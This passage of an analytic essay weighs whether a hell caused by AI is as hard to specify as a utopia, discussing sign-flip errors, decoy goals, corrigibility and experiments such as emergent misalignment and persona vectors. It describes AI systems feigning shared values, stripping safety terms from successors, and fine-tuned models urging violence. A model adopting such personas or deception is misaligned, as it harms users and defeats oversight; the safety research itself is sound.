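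That much computing power may never exist, so the essay also estimates how much information a slightly superhuman AI would need in a form it could use. The high estimate is a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology, which come to between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte. The low estimate is based on zookeepers, who can look after a species with perhaps twenty thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, and on parents, who manage with about 100 megabytes of learned advice. Even the lowest figure, 100 megabytes, is 800 million bits, or 80,000 times the 10,000 bits in the toy example.

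These figures estimate how much information a cautious AI would need at the start to learn the rest, assuming it already has access to a language model and the internet. The essay's author makes clear that they don't measure *K*(*V*), and suspects that a complete model of human values in any usable format would be vast. The low-end figure would be enough for something like a zoo for humans, not a utopia. The author considers such a zoo much better than extinction as long as conditions could improve.

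The estimate supports Ruthenis's claim that a utopia takes many thousands of bits to specify, but it is weak evidence about whether a hell takes as many. The textbooks contain mostly facts, which a capable AI could look up for itself. If those facts count toward the specification, a hell for human beings needs many of them too, because its ruler would have to feed the victims and keep them alive. If they don't count, both specifications are shorter, but nobody has estimated by how much.

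*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) makes a related conjecture: many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. A formal specification is a program that checks whether any other program does the task properly. At 30 characters a line, a million lines is 240 million bits, about a third of the essay's lowest figure. Both numbers are guesses, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence. The paper's examples of tasks that are hard to specify include drafting emails and translating languages. If such ordinary tasks take this much information to specify, tormenting minds could too, and then 1,000 bits is far too low an estimate for a hell.

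Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human values are complicated because human irrationality is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to separate their preferences from such distortions and measure the size of each. People also disagree about what is rational, and the order of questions can change a person's answers about their own values. This is good evidence that extracting values from behaviour takes a lot of information. But much of that information describes how people make mistakes, and an AI could pursue the right goal without it. A hell's designer could ignore nearly all of it, because these biases make no difference to someone in agony.

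Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, offers some indirect support for the idea that many conditions cost more than a few. Nayebi asks how many messages a group of humans and AIs must exchange before they roughly agree on several objectives, and proves that a number of the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²)

is enough. *M* is the number of objectives, *N* the number of humans and AIs, *D* the largest number of possible states in any task, *ε* the disagreement they tolerate and *δ* the probability of failure they accept. Going from two objectives to 20 multiplies the first term by ten and the second by a thousand. If one treats each condition of a utopia as an objective, agreement on a utopia could take far more communication than agreement on a hell. Still, the number of messages two parties exchange is a different quantity from the length of a goal, and the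 formula gives a number that suffices, which may be more than they need.

These estimates also depend on what the AI already knows. The first comment on the LessWrong essay notes that human values take far fewer bits to specify to someone who has a snapshot of the internet. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a form of Kolmogorov complexity that uses a language model instead of an ordinary programming language.

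### Harm that nobody can fully define or describe

If some parts of human values can't be written down at all, the comparison changes again. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be the information in an AI's specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average number of bits it takes to settle whether a situation is harmful, and the mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that

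*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains. In Young's illustration, people's labels for 1,000 cases of medical triage have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and an AI's predictions capture 0.4 of them.

The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It doesn't follow, as Young reasons, that the truth about harm must contain information the specification lacks because it is external to the specification. A table of football results is external to the matches, but it can record every score. Young grants that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference. The more modest point, that the concept of harm is ambiguous, is easier to defend. Doctors choosing between one severely injured patient and five moderately injured ones may disagree about which choice does less harm, even if they agree on every medical fact.

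Even a rigorous version of the theorem would weaken Ruthenis's premise more than support it, because a perfect utopia has to exclude every kind of harm, including the disputed ones, while a hell needs only one kind, which can be one that nobody disputes. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which would make severe bodily pain one of the easiest harms to specify. However, a utopia doesn't have to be perfect. A world that got the hard triage cases wrong could still be wonderful, so the impossibility of specifying harm completely wouldn't rule out a good future.

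Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asks whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to us, and thinks it must be possible. There is a limit to what anyone can describe to a human, and a tighter limit if the description must not change that person's values. An AI could presumably hide the horror beyond those limits. But he thinks a trustworthy AI could always summarise what was wrong, by naming the value that the world violates and explaining how that value follows from what people care about. Human values come from humans, so if nobody could trace a violation back to what people care about, even in outline, it would hardly count as one.

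A hell that humans can't describe may still take few bits to specify, because a short goal can have an incomprehensible result. The goal of minimising *V* takes *K*(*V*) + *c* bits whether or not any human could understand the world it produces. Indescribability alone therefore doesn't support Ruthenis's argument. Armstrong's question is whether people could recognise a hell, which matters more for avoiding one than for working out how hard it is to specify.

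In reply to Armstrong, Kaj Sotala distinguished between worlds whose inhabitants suffer and worlds that only look bad from outside, like the one in *Brave New World*, where people are content but shallow. Identifying the shallow world as bad requires a good understanding of human values. Sotala thought that identifying a world of suffering only requires a reasonable definition of suffering and a check for large amounts of it. Armstrong objected that a superintelligence could hide the suffering so well that nobody would find it. Sotala agreed, but still thought that looking for suffering was easier than working out human values first. If hells are bad because of the suffering in them, their designer doesn't need most of *V* either.

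Another commenter on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* asked whether pain has a maximum intensity. If it does, an AI trying to create the worst possible world would eventually reach that maximum and have to violate other values too. It would then need to know a great deal about what people care about, and its goal might take nearly as many bits to specify as *V*. If pain has no maximum, the AI would do better to keep redesigning its victims' brains to feel more of it. The simple goal of maximising pain might then lead to the same world as -*V*, in which case even the worst possible hell would take far fewer bits to specify than a utopia.

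## How small errors in good goals could produce a hell

The description length of a goal measures how much someone has to specify when starting from nothing. An AI that already holds *V* is a very different starting point. The conditional complexity *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y* as an input, and for a reversed goal it is tiny:

*K*(-*V*|*V*) ≤ *c*

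Here *c* is the number of bits needed to add a minus sign, perhaps eight. Specifying the worst possible world from scratch takes thousands of bits, but once a designer has installed *V*, it takes only about eight more.

Ruthenis argues that an accidental hell is very unlikely because -*V* is as hard to specify as *V*, and nobody with weak tools would get thousands of bits right by chance. But the same symmetry means that someone who had specified *V* correctly would be only a small error away from -*V*. We can't infer from the error's small size how often people would make it. A payroll program is also one character away from charging employees instead of paying them, and companies rarely make that mistake.

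The earlier numerical example shows how much the frequency matters. In that example, weak tools led to an accidental hell with a probability of 0.005%. Now suppose that every project whose tools exceed the 10,000 bits needed for *V* has a 1% chance of reversing the sign and not noticing. *B* exceeds 10,000 half the time, so sign errors cause a hell with a probability of 50% × 1% = 0.5%. That is a hundred times the first figure, and half the 1% probability of a deliberate hell. (Strictly, the error only produces a hell for people who wanted a utopia, which lowers the 0.5% to 0.49%. Someone who wanted a hell would get a utopia.)

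A project with 20,000 bits runs the same risk of this kind of accident as one with 10,001, so waiting for stronger tools doesn't help unless they also make sign errors rarer.

### Whether anyone would catch a reversed sign

Even perfectly reliable alignment tools will install a reversed goal if someone gives them one. A fault can also reverse the goal after it is installed.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers both hardware faults and human error as ways an AI's goal could go wrong. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, but error-correcting memory uses extra bits to detect and repair such changes. Tomasik is slightly more worried about human error, and recalls college physics problems that he got right except for a minus sign. He suggests sanity checks and having independent teams each specify the goal.

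In the example, a second team would help a lot. If two teams each reverse the sign 1% of the time, and any disagreement between them stops the launch, the error gets through only when both teams make it, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. The probability of a hell from sign errors falls to 50% × 0.01% = 0.005%, the same as the original figure for weak tools. This assumes that the teams' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Some programs maximise a reward and others minimise a loss. If both teams misunderstand which convention the rest of the system follows, they will both reverse the sign, and no disagreement will stop the launch.

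The online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* was about how likely such an error is to survive. Anirandis started it after learning that a reversed sign had already occurred in a real training run. One commenter considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the reverse of the intended goal, and put the chance that it kills everyone before anybody notices at under one in a million. Most likely it would fail to learn, as had happened to the commenter many times, and otherwise its designers would see that something was wrong and turn it off. The commenter found the bug more plausible in an AI that already knew a great deal about the world when its designers gave it a goal to interpret literally, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

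Language models fit neither description well. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text and shape their behaviour afterwards, so the models gain much of their ability before they have the goal. But developers don't insert the goal as a formula, and a model doesn't interpret it literally.

Another participant was less reassured, suggesting that an important AI might learn faster than people expect, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or that training might not include a period in which the AI is misaligned but still too stupid to hide it. The commenter started with a probability of roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 during the exchange. That is about 0.003%, close to the 0.005% in the example, but both numbers are guesses, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

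The two also disagreed about what to do. The worried commenter thought the fix would take little effort, since an extra hour or so of checking the code could have prevented the real error. The other replied that warning AI developers about it would mainly convince them that people who worry about AI risk are crazy. Both thought developers would probably catch such an error in time.

Anirandis asked whether the sign of an AI's goal could flip after training. This is harder to dismiss than an earlier flip, because the system would already be capable and would have passed its pre-launch tests. It might also pretend to be helpful. The reply that deception takes time to learn applies to an AI trained on the reversed goal from the start, but not to one that acquired its skills before the flip.

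Many sign errors would be far less harmful than a reversal of *V*. In another online discussion, a commenter compared sign errors to bugs in a website that ranks comments by votes. If the site reverses the ranking, the worst comments appear at the top. If it makes upvotes lower a comment's score, the top comments are ones that hardly anyone has voted on. A reversal deep inside an AI could likewise stop it from exploring new strategies, making it useless. A sign error can produce the worst possible world only if everything else works almost perfectly. A failed project is therefore very unlikely to produce that outcome, but a successful one meets the condition by definition.

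### Reversed goals and misunderstood goals

A near miss is an AI whose goals are almost the ones its designers intended. The harm may be enormous, unlike in ordinary safety work, where a near miss is an accident that nearly happened and harmed nobody. *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (Gloor, 2016), a paper for the Foundational Research Institute, treats near misses as a separate source of suffering, alongside AIs that people control and misuse and AIs that nobody controls.

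Tomasik describes two examples. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, but an error makes it minimise them. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is. The creatures it builds have slightly abnormal brains and live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

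The two futures differ mainly in the density of suffering, which is the amount produced per unit of matter or computing power. SignFlip optimises for suffering, so its density is as high as physics allows. In MisconfiguredMinds suffering is a side effect, and Tomasik expects its density to be vastly lower. If it were a million times lower, SignFlip would add as much expected suffering as MisconfiguredMinds if it were a million times less likely. MisconfiguredMinds would still be a hell if its inhabitants suffer much more than they enjoy. If their illness is mild enough that they have slightly more happiness than suffering, people with different exchange rates will again disagree about whether it is a hell.

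Tomasik gives a real example of a sign error in written instructions. In 2016, John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security warning. A member of the campaign's IT staff replied that the email was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. An aide acted on the reply, and hackers got into the account. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A gibberish reply would have done no damage, because nobody could have acted on it.

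Mercy releases, in which Buddhists set captive animals free, are closer to MisconfiguredMinds. Some organisations now order birds in bulk to release them, and hunters catch the birds again. If nobody cared about birds, nobody would trap them for this purpose. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still does more good than harm, but doubts that the same must hold for a powerful AI.

No simple goal is safest against both kinds of error. The next table compares three goals, where *H* is total happiness and *S* is total suffering.

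| Goal | If the sign flips | If the AI misunderstands what a happy mind is |
|---|---|---|
| *H* - *S* (classical utilitarianism) | As much suffering as possible | Space full of unhappy minds |
| -*S* (negative utilitarianism) | As much suffering as possible | No reason to fill space with minds |
| *H* (only happiness counts) | No happiness, and no reason to create suffering | Space full of unhappy minds |

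Someone who fears sign errors might therefore prefer an AI that ignores suffering, which seems perverse. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for the view that only happiness matters. Such an AI's goals would also give it no reason to avoid causing pain when that was an efficient way to produce more happiness.

He shows with a short calculation why a goal of preventing suffering is especially risky to reverse. Let *M* be the greatest amount of suffering that could exist, and suppose the future will contain 10^-6 *M* if nobody intervenes. An AI that works perfectly can remove at most that amount. If the sign of its goal flips, which happens with probability *p*, it creates *M* instead, so the expected suffering is *pM*. Building the AI therefore increases expected suffering if *p* is greater than 10^-6. Reversing a goal of making paperclips does much less damage, because the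 future will contain few paperclips anyway.

A 1 in 30,000 chance of a flip would be over 30 times the 10^-6 threshold, while a chance of under one in a million would be below it. The result is therefore sensitive to a probability that nobody can estimate well, and the threshold is only a placeholder. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He thinks concern about suffering does a lot of good among people who can research these problems, but he is less sure about explicitly writing it into an AI's goals.

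More human concern for animals could also worsen MisconfiguredMinds, because an AI that had learned to care about animals could create a future full of unhappy ones by mistake. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. By their standards, a future full of unhappy cows would contain more suffering than one full of unhappy people.

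On the other hand, a near miss might be milder than a complete failure. An AI that has learned most human values may have learned never to create minds in the worst kinds of agony. A paperclip maximiser has no such inhibition, and might cause agony as a by-product of making paperclips. A near miss could also distort the idea of sentience in a way that leads to far fewer sentient beings. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall, but suspects that goals close to SignFlip, even if very unlikely, could be terrible enough to outweigh the milder cases.

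### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a different kind of near miss, in which one value is left out rather than reversed. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system doesn't need anything like human boredom. It does have to try new things to discover better ways to reach its goals, but this only requires an efficient amount of exploration. Most possible agents would search for a while and then spend the rest of their time on the best option they had found. The human wish for steady novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

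He also imagines a mind that values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether either has happened. Another imagined mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He uses these cases to argue that losing just one of several dimensions of value would make the future worthless.

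But none of these futures is a hell. Yudkowsky calls the likely result dull and pointless. No one in the world of endless repetition needs to suffer, and a classical utilitarian might even consider it splendid, since every moment is as pleasant as the AI could make it. Forcing the same experience on people who could still get bored would torment them, but an AI that had every other human value would presumably care about their distress and either stop or create beings who didn't mind.

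Fragility therefore makes a utopia harder to reach without making a hell much more likely. If one of the 20 conditions for a utopia in the toy example goes missing at random, there is a 5% chance that it is the one that rules out severe pain. Even then, the AI would only be indifferent to pain and would still need a reason to cause it. This supports the optimists' answer to Ruthenis, that most sets of partly right values lead to a wasted future. The argument doesn't apply to reversals, which turn concern about pain into a desire for it.

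### An AI that only appears to share human values

An AI might also act as if it held human values because doing so was temporarily useful to it. In reply to Ruthenis, the person who asked *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* suggested that a hell could be more likely than usual if developers don't notice this.

It isn't obvious why the probability should be higher. If the AI's real goal has nothing to do with people, Ruthenis's premise about near-random preferences applies, and everyone dies quickly. One possible reason is that training shapes the real goal as well as the pretence. An AI that has learned to please people might develop a distorted goal that involves them, such as keeping them alive to express approval. That goal would already contain many of the bits that a random goal lacks.

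To imitate good values convincingly, an AI also needs an accurate model of them. The AI would then contain a description of *V*, or something close to it, and by the formula above, describing -*V* would take few further bits. This is dangerous only if something connects that knowledge to the AI's goal, since a historian can understand a massacre in detail without wanting to commit one. The more practical problem is that good behaviour would no longer be evidence of a good goal. A second team might find the written goal correct, and the AI might behave well in tests, even though it was pursuing something else.

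### Keeping an AI far from -*V*

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry proposes preventing reversed goals by never building an AI that is close to having them. He calls this hyperexistential separation. Two AIs are close in "design space" if a small change turns one into the other, even if they behave in completely different ways. An AI that maximises *V* and one that maximises -*V* are close because they differ by a minus sign, yet they produce the best and worst possible worlds.

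In his thought experiment, the designers have written down *V* exactly and put it into an AI, but they aren't completely sure that they have aligned the AI with it. He thinks they should not build this AI, because if something goes wrong, it already contains a precise description of the worst possible world. An extortionist could also use that description to choose what to threaten. Specifying an outcome so that an AI will avoid it can therefore make that outcome more likely.

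A calculator that answers 34 when asked for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that answers -34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky accepts that people will have to treat extinction the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. Removing its internal limits might be enough to turn one into the other. But he thinks the designs that would produce a hell occupy a much smaller part of the design space, so designers can stay away from all of them and still build something useful. He considers this worthwhile even if the probability of a hell is already tiny, because the outcome would be so bad.

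Gloor's 2016 paper recommends "fail-safe" measures for a similar reason. These measures reduce how much suffering an AI causes if people lose control of it, but they don't prevent the loss of control. Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right.

### A decoy for a reversed AI

The simplest protection would be to give a reversed AI something harmless to pursue. Yudkowsky considers adding a term *W* to the AI's goal:

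*U* = *V* + *W*

*W* assigns its lowest possible value to somebody writing a certain number on a piece of paper. The number is 17 plus the SHA256 hash of the word "Nopenopenope". SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a long string of apparently random digits, so nobody will write the number by chance. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, the AI will cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

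For this to work, the paper must score lower than torment. Suppose the AI can use a given amount of matter either for torment, which scores -1, or for paper, which scores -1,000. A sign flip changes these scores to +1 and +1,000, so the AI chooses paper.

An AI able to redesign itself would remove *W*. The paper, which the AI ranks below torment, would exist only because *W* mentions it, since nobody else has any reason to produce it. Suppose the chance of a sign flip is one in a million. If the AI's successor still has *W*, the expected loss from a flip is 1,000 millionths per unit of matter. Without *W*, a flipped successor would create torment instead, and the expected loss would be one millionth per unit. Deleting *W* is therefore a great improvement by the AI's own standard. Any decoy strong enough to attract a reversed AI gives the working AI the same reason to remove it.

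To fix this, Yudkowsky suggests making *W* refer to an event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe, such as pebbles on a beach forming a certain rare pattern. Deleting *W* wouldn't stop the pebbles from forming that pattern, so the AI would have a reason to keep *W* in its successors so that they prevent the pattern. But designers would then have to choose the weight of *W* carefully, because the AI will neglect *V* and devote all its resources to removing the last tiny chance of the event if the weight is too large, and a reversed AI will prefer torment if it is too small. Yudkowsky doesn't show that any weight avoids both problems.

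The repair also fails if the error affects only part of the goal. If the sign of *V* flips but the sign of *W* doesn't, the AI maximises -*V* + *W*, so it creates torment and avoids the decoy.

Stuart Armstrong has suggested a different construction. Let *X* be a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or -1, such as the position of a switch, and let *G* measure how good the world is, from 0 to 1. The AI's goal is to maximise the product *XG*, so it sets *X* to 1 and makes *G* as large as possible, for a score of 1. If an error flips the goal and the AI minimises *XG* instead, it sets *X* to -1 and again makes *G* as large as possible, for a score of -1. The AI creates the same good world in both cases, except for the position of the switch. This protects against a flip of the whole goal, but an error inside *G* could still make the AI create a bad world, and designers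 would still have to write down *G*.

### An AI that doesn't represent what is worse than death

Yudkowsky prefers a solution that leaves *V* out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and would never contain a full account of human values, least of all the parts that describe fates worse than death. It would avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. It wouldn't need to rank torture as worse than a broken window, because it would avoid causing either.

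Flipping the sign of this AI's goal might make it seek large effects, which could easily kill everybody, but the reversed goal wouldn't specify torment. The conditional complexity of a hell given the AI's goal therefore rises from eight bits towards the number needed to specify a hell from nothing, and Ruthenis's reassurance applies again. How much safety this provides depends on that number, which may be far smaller than the number needed to specify *V* if a hell needs only minds and pain.

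The proposal rules out some popular approaches to alignment. If an early AI has the goal of learning everything that people value, it will eventually have all the information in *V*, including which worlds rank last. Yudkowsky allows an AI to learn from labeled examples, provided that people give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. He warns that an unlucky error might still lead such an AI to the real *V*.

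The entry dates from 2017 or earlier, and language models have since made part of the proposal much harder to carry out. Their training text contains many descriptions of torture, along with people's opinions about it. Developers could still try to keep this information out of the AI's goal, but they can't easily keep it out of its knowledge. If they succeeded with the goal, the AI would be further from a hell than one that maximises *V*, though perhaps not as far as Yudkowsky had hoped.

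A comment on the entry makes the more basic objection that an AI unable to tell a hell from extinction won't prefer extinction when those are the only options. In the commenter's smaller example, the AI would never help a severely ill person die, even if the person begged. The commenter admits that this matters only if such terrible choices arise. The proposal protects against errors in the AI's goal, but the AI may handle some disasters badly as a result. That is a good trade if sign errors are more likely than a forced choice between a hell and extinction. This seems plausible for an AI that does small tasks under close supervision, but much less so for one that has to fight off a hostile rival.

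Another comment questions whether anyone can teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, because values are comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. The shared label for death and worse fates removes only the comparisons at the bottom of the scale. An AI that learns that a headache is worse than no headache, and that a migraine is worse than a headache, could still infer that agony is worse than either without ever seeing an example of it. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it very little information about pain, and it might then cause pain without recognising it.

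### Aiming for an AI that accepts correction

In a related proposal, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that designers don't have to specify human values in advance. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and helps them do so. With this as its only goal, the AI would try to give a chosen person, called the principal, as much power as possible to guide and correct it.

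A near miss on corrigibility might be less dangerous than a near miss on *V*. An AI that is 90% corrigible may want to help its designers fix the remaining 10%, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong version of *V* has a reason to resist any change. Corrigibility is also a simpler goal than *V*, so there is less to get wrong. But an AI needs to understand people very well to follow their guidance, so it would still know a lot about what they fear.

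Max Harms developed the framework on which the paper builds, and later found a serious sign problem in his own mathematics. He had defined a person's power as the expected gain, by the person's own values, from acting on those values instead of on some other random set. In simplified form, the AI was supposed to maximise the average of

*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) - *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values picked at random from those a person might hold. The function *f* is the world that the AI creates, given the values the person really has (the first input) and the values the person's actions express (the second input). In both terms, the person really has values *v*′ and the resulting world is scored by *v*. The person acts on *v* in the first term and on *v*′ in the second, which is subtracted from the first.

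Harms expected the AI to do whatever people's actions suggested they wanted, since that raises the first term. He overlooked a better strategy, in which the AI first checks whether a person's actions match their real values. If they don't match, it obeys. If they do match, only the subtracted term counts, so the AI gains by making the world as bad as possible according to the values people are most likely to hold. When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel and the AI loses nothing. People's actions mostly match their values, so an AI with this goal would usually ruin the world, and might torture people to do it.

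None of the researchers who had read the work seem to have noticed the error, although Harms says few people had checked the mathematics closely. He regards the episode as very weak evidence that sign errors could cause a hell. The episode is also a warning about proposals that try to stay away from *V*, because this one reintroduced human values in its definition of power. Removing the second term would fix the error, but the AI might then gather power for itself whenever a person's wishes were unclear. Harms now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values.

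## What experiments on language models show about reversed values

Ruthenis's argument assumes that current training methods pick an AI's preferences almost at random, and that bad values take about as many bits to install as good ones. Researchers can partly test both assumptions on existing systems. The most useful evidence comes from language models, which developers first train on human text (pretraining) and then train further to shape their behaviour (fine-tuning). Researchers have turned several of these models malicious, sometimes by accident.

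### What a model already knows

A model has to represent both kind and cruel people to predict human writing, so a designer may only have to select one or the other. If *G* is a goal and *M* is the trained model, selecting *G* takes *K*(*G*|*M*) bits. That number could be tiny even if *K*(*G*), the number of bits needed to specify *G* without the model, is in the millions.

An OpenAI study suggests how short such a pointer could be. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) split the internal activity of the language model GPT-4o into 2.1 million features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One of them, which they named the toxic persona, responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Pointing to one of the 2.1 million features takes 21 bits. If one of these features stood for a hell,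 an AI that pursued a feature chosen at random would have a 1 in 2.1 million chance of producing that hell. The earlier estimate, for a 1,000-bit hell and an AI whose goal is random in every bit, was 1 in 10^301.

The pointer is short only because pretraining has already done most of the work. Apart from a small correction,

*K*(*G*) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(*G*|*M*)

so if a goal is complicated and the pointer to it is short, most of the bits must be in *M*. Someone could object that pretraining therefore saves nothing, since it has to settle every question that the pointer leaves out.

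The objection is right about the total number of bits, but some bits are much easier to supply than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds roughly 10^15 bits, more than a network can store. Developers collect this text anyway to make models more capable, and it also supplies descriptions of good and evil. Whoever chooses the goal then only has to add a pointer to one of them. This is compatible with Ruthenis's premise that a hell and a utopia are about equally hard to specify, but it weakens the case that poor tools can't achieve either. The two pointers may also differ in length, since human literature contains plenty of convincing villains but no generally accepted utopia.

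### A reward with the wrong sign

The oldest relevant experiment happened by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four possible continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a second model to give any continuation a score, *r*. The language model learned to write continuations that scored well. A penalty for drifting too far from natural language kept it from scoring well with nonsense. Without the penalty, it wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

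In simplified form, the training maximised *r* - *βD*, where *D* is the distance from natural language and *β* is the weight of the penalty. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would have changed the expression to -*r* + *βD*, which rewards a model for drifting away from natural language and would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two flips cancelled out for *D* and the training maximised -*r* - *βD*. This trained the model to write the worst continuation it could in fluent English.

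The instructions had told the human judges to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested letting any judge halt the training, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line.

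This bug set off the online discussion of sign-flip errors, and it shows that SignFlip can happen in practice, at least on a small scale. A single bug reversed a scoring model trained on thousands of human judgements. The reversed model aimed for exactly what the instructions had ranked last, which supports Yudkowsky's warning about describing outcomes so that an AI will avoid them. The bug is also consistent with the more reassuring view that most sign errors just break a system, because this one needed a second flip to do its damage. We can't estimate how often such errors happen from one known case.

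### Insecure code and broad malice

In the 2019 case, the model was rewarded for bad output. Betley and colleagues reported a stranger result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with code that contained security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery as an accident, and according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

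Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code, presented as material for a security course. Most of the malice disappeared, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The code was nearly identical, so the difference apparently came from the intention it implied.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team had registered the 48 in advance but picked the eight after seeing the results, because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate. In their own replication, Schreiber and Goldstein asked two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a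 betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

Training on thousands of snippets of bad code moved the models in a direction that people recognise as evil. If training picked preferences at random, it should have produced a jumble of unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues got the same result with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests was just as vulnerable, so safety training doesn't seem to be the cause.

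Wang and colleagues' most relevant experiment for the argument about bits used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains very little information compared with a set of 6,000 complete answers, from which a model could in principle copy the malice. Models that earned high scores for wrong answers still became broadly misaligned, and some of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

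Nadaf gives two explanations for why training on narrow bad data changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. On the inference account, bad data is evidence about whoever wrote it, and a model that updates its idea of the author will change its answers on every subject. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. A toy calculation shows why a few examples could be enough on the first account. Suppose a model initially puts the odds of a malicious author at one in a million, and each example is twice as likely to come from such an author as from an ordinary one. Each example then doubles the odds, so after twenty examples the two kinds of author are about equally likely. Real training is much less efficient. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe after about 1,000 examples.

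### The internal direction for evil

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, a more direct way of selecting a character. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers have the model answer questions while playing an evil character and again while playing a harmless one, average the activity for each, and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is a direction, and adding it to the model's activity makes the answers more evil.

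The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a person only has to supply a description of the trait in ordinary language. The description of the evil trait in *Steering at the Source* (2026) covers causing humans to suffer out of malice, putting their destruction or torment above all other goals, and taking satisfaction in their pain. This is close to the goal of a suffering maximiser. It is about 400 characters long, and a description of a saint could be just as short. At eight bits a character, that makes 3,200 bits, compared with 10,000 for the goals in the toy example.

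In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when such directions appear. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, they could extract one for evil within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Its effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. They suggest that the direction for evil appears early because evil is simple and common online. They didn't look for a direction for kindness, so their work doesn't show that evil is easier to learn than good.

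The early direction for evil also worked on the finished model, even though training to make it helpful and harmless had reduced how strongly it expressed the trait. That training had not removed the trait. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's hyperexistential separation, because shifting a language model's activations along one direction can bring out the cruelty it learned about in pretraining. The effect also depends on the sign of the shift. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by adding the toxic persona feature, and suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models by subtracting it.

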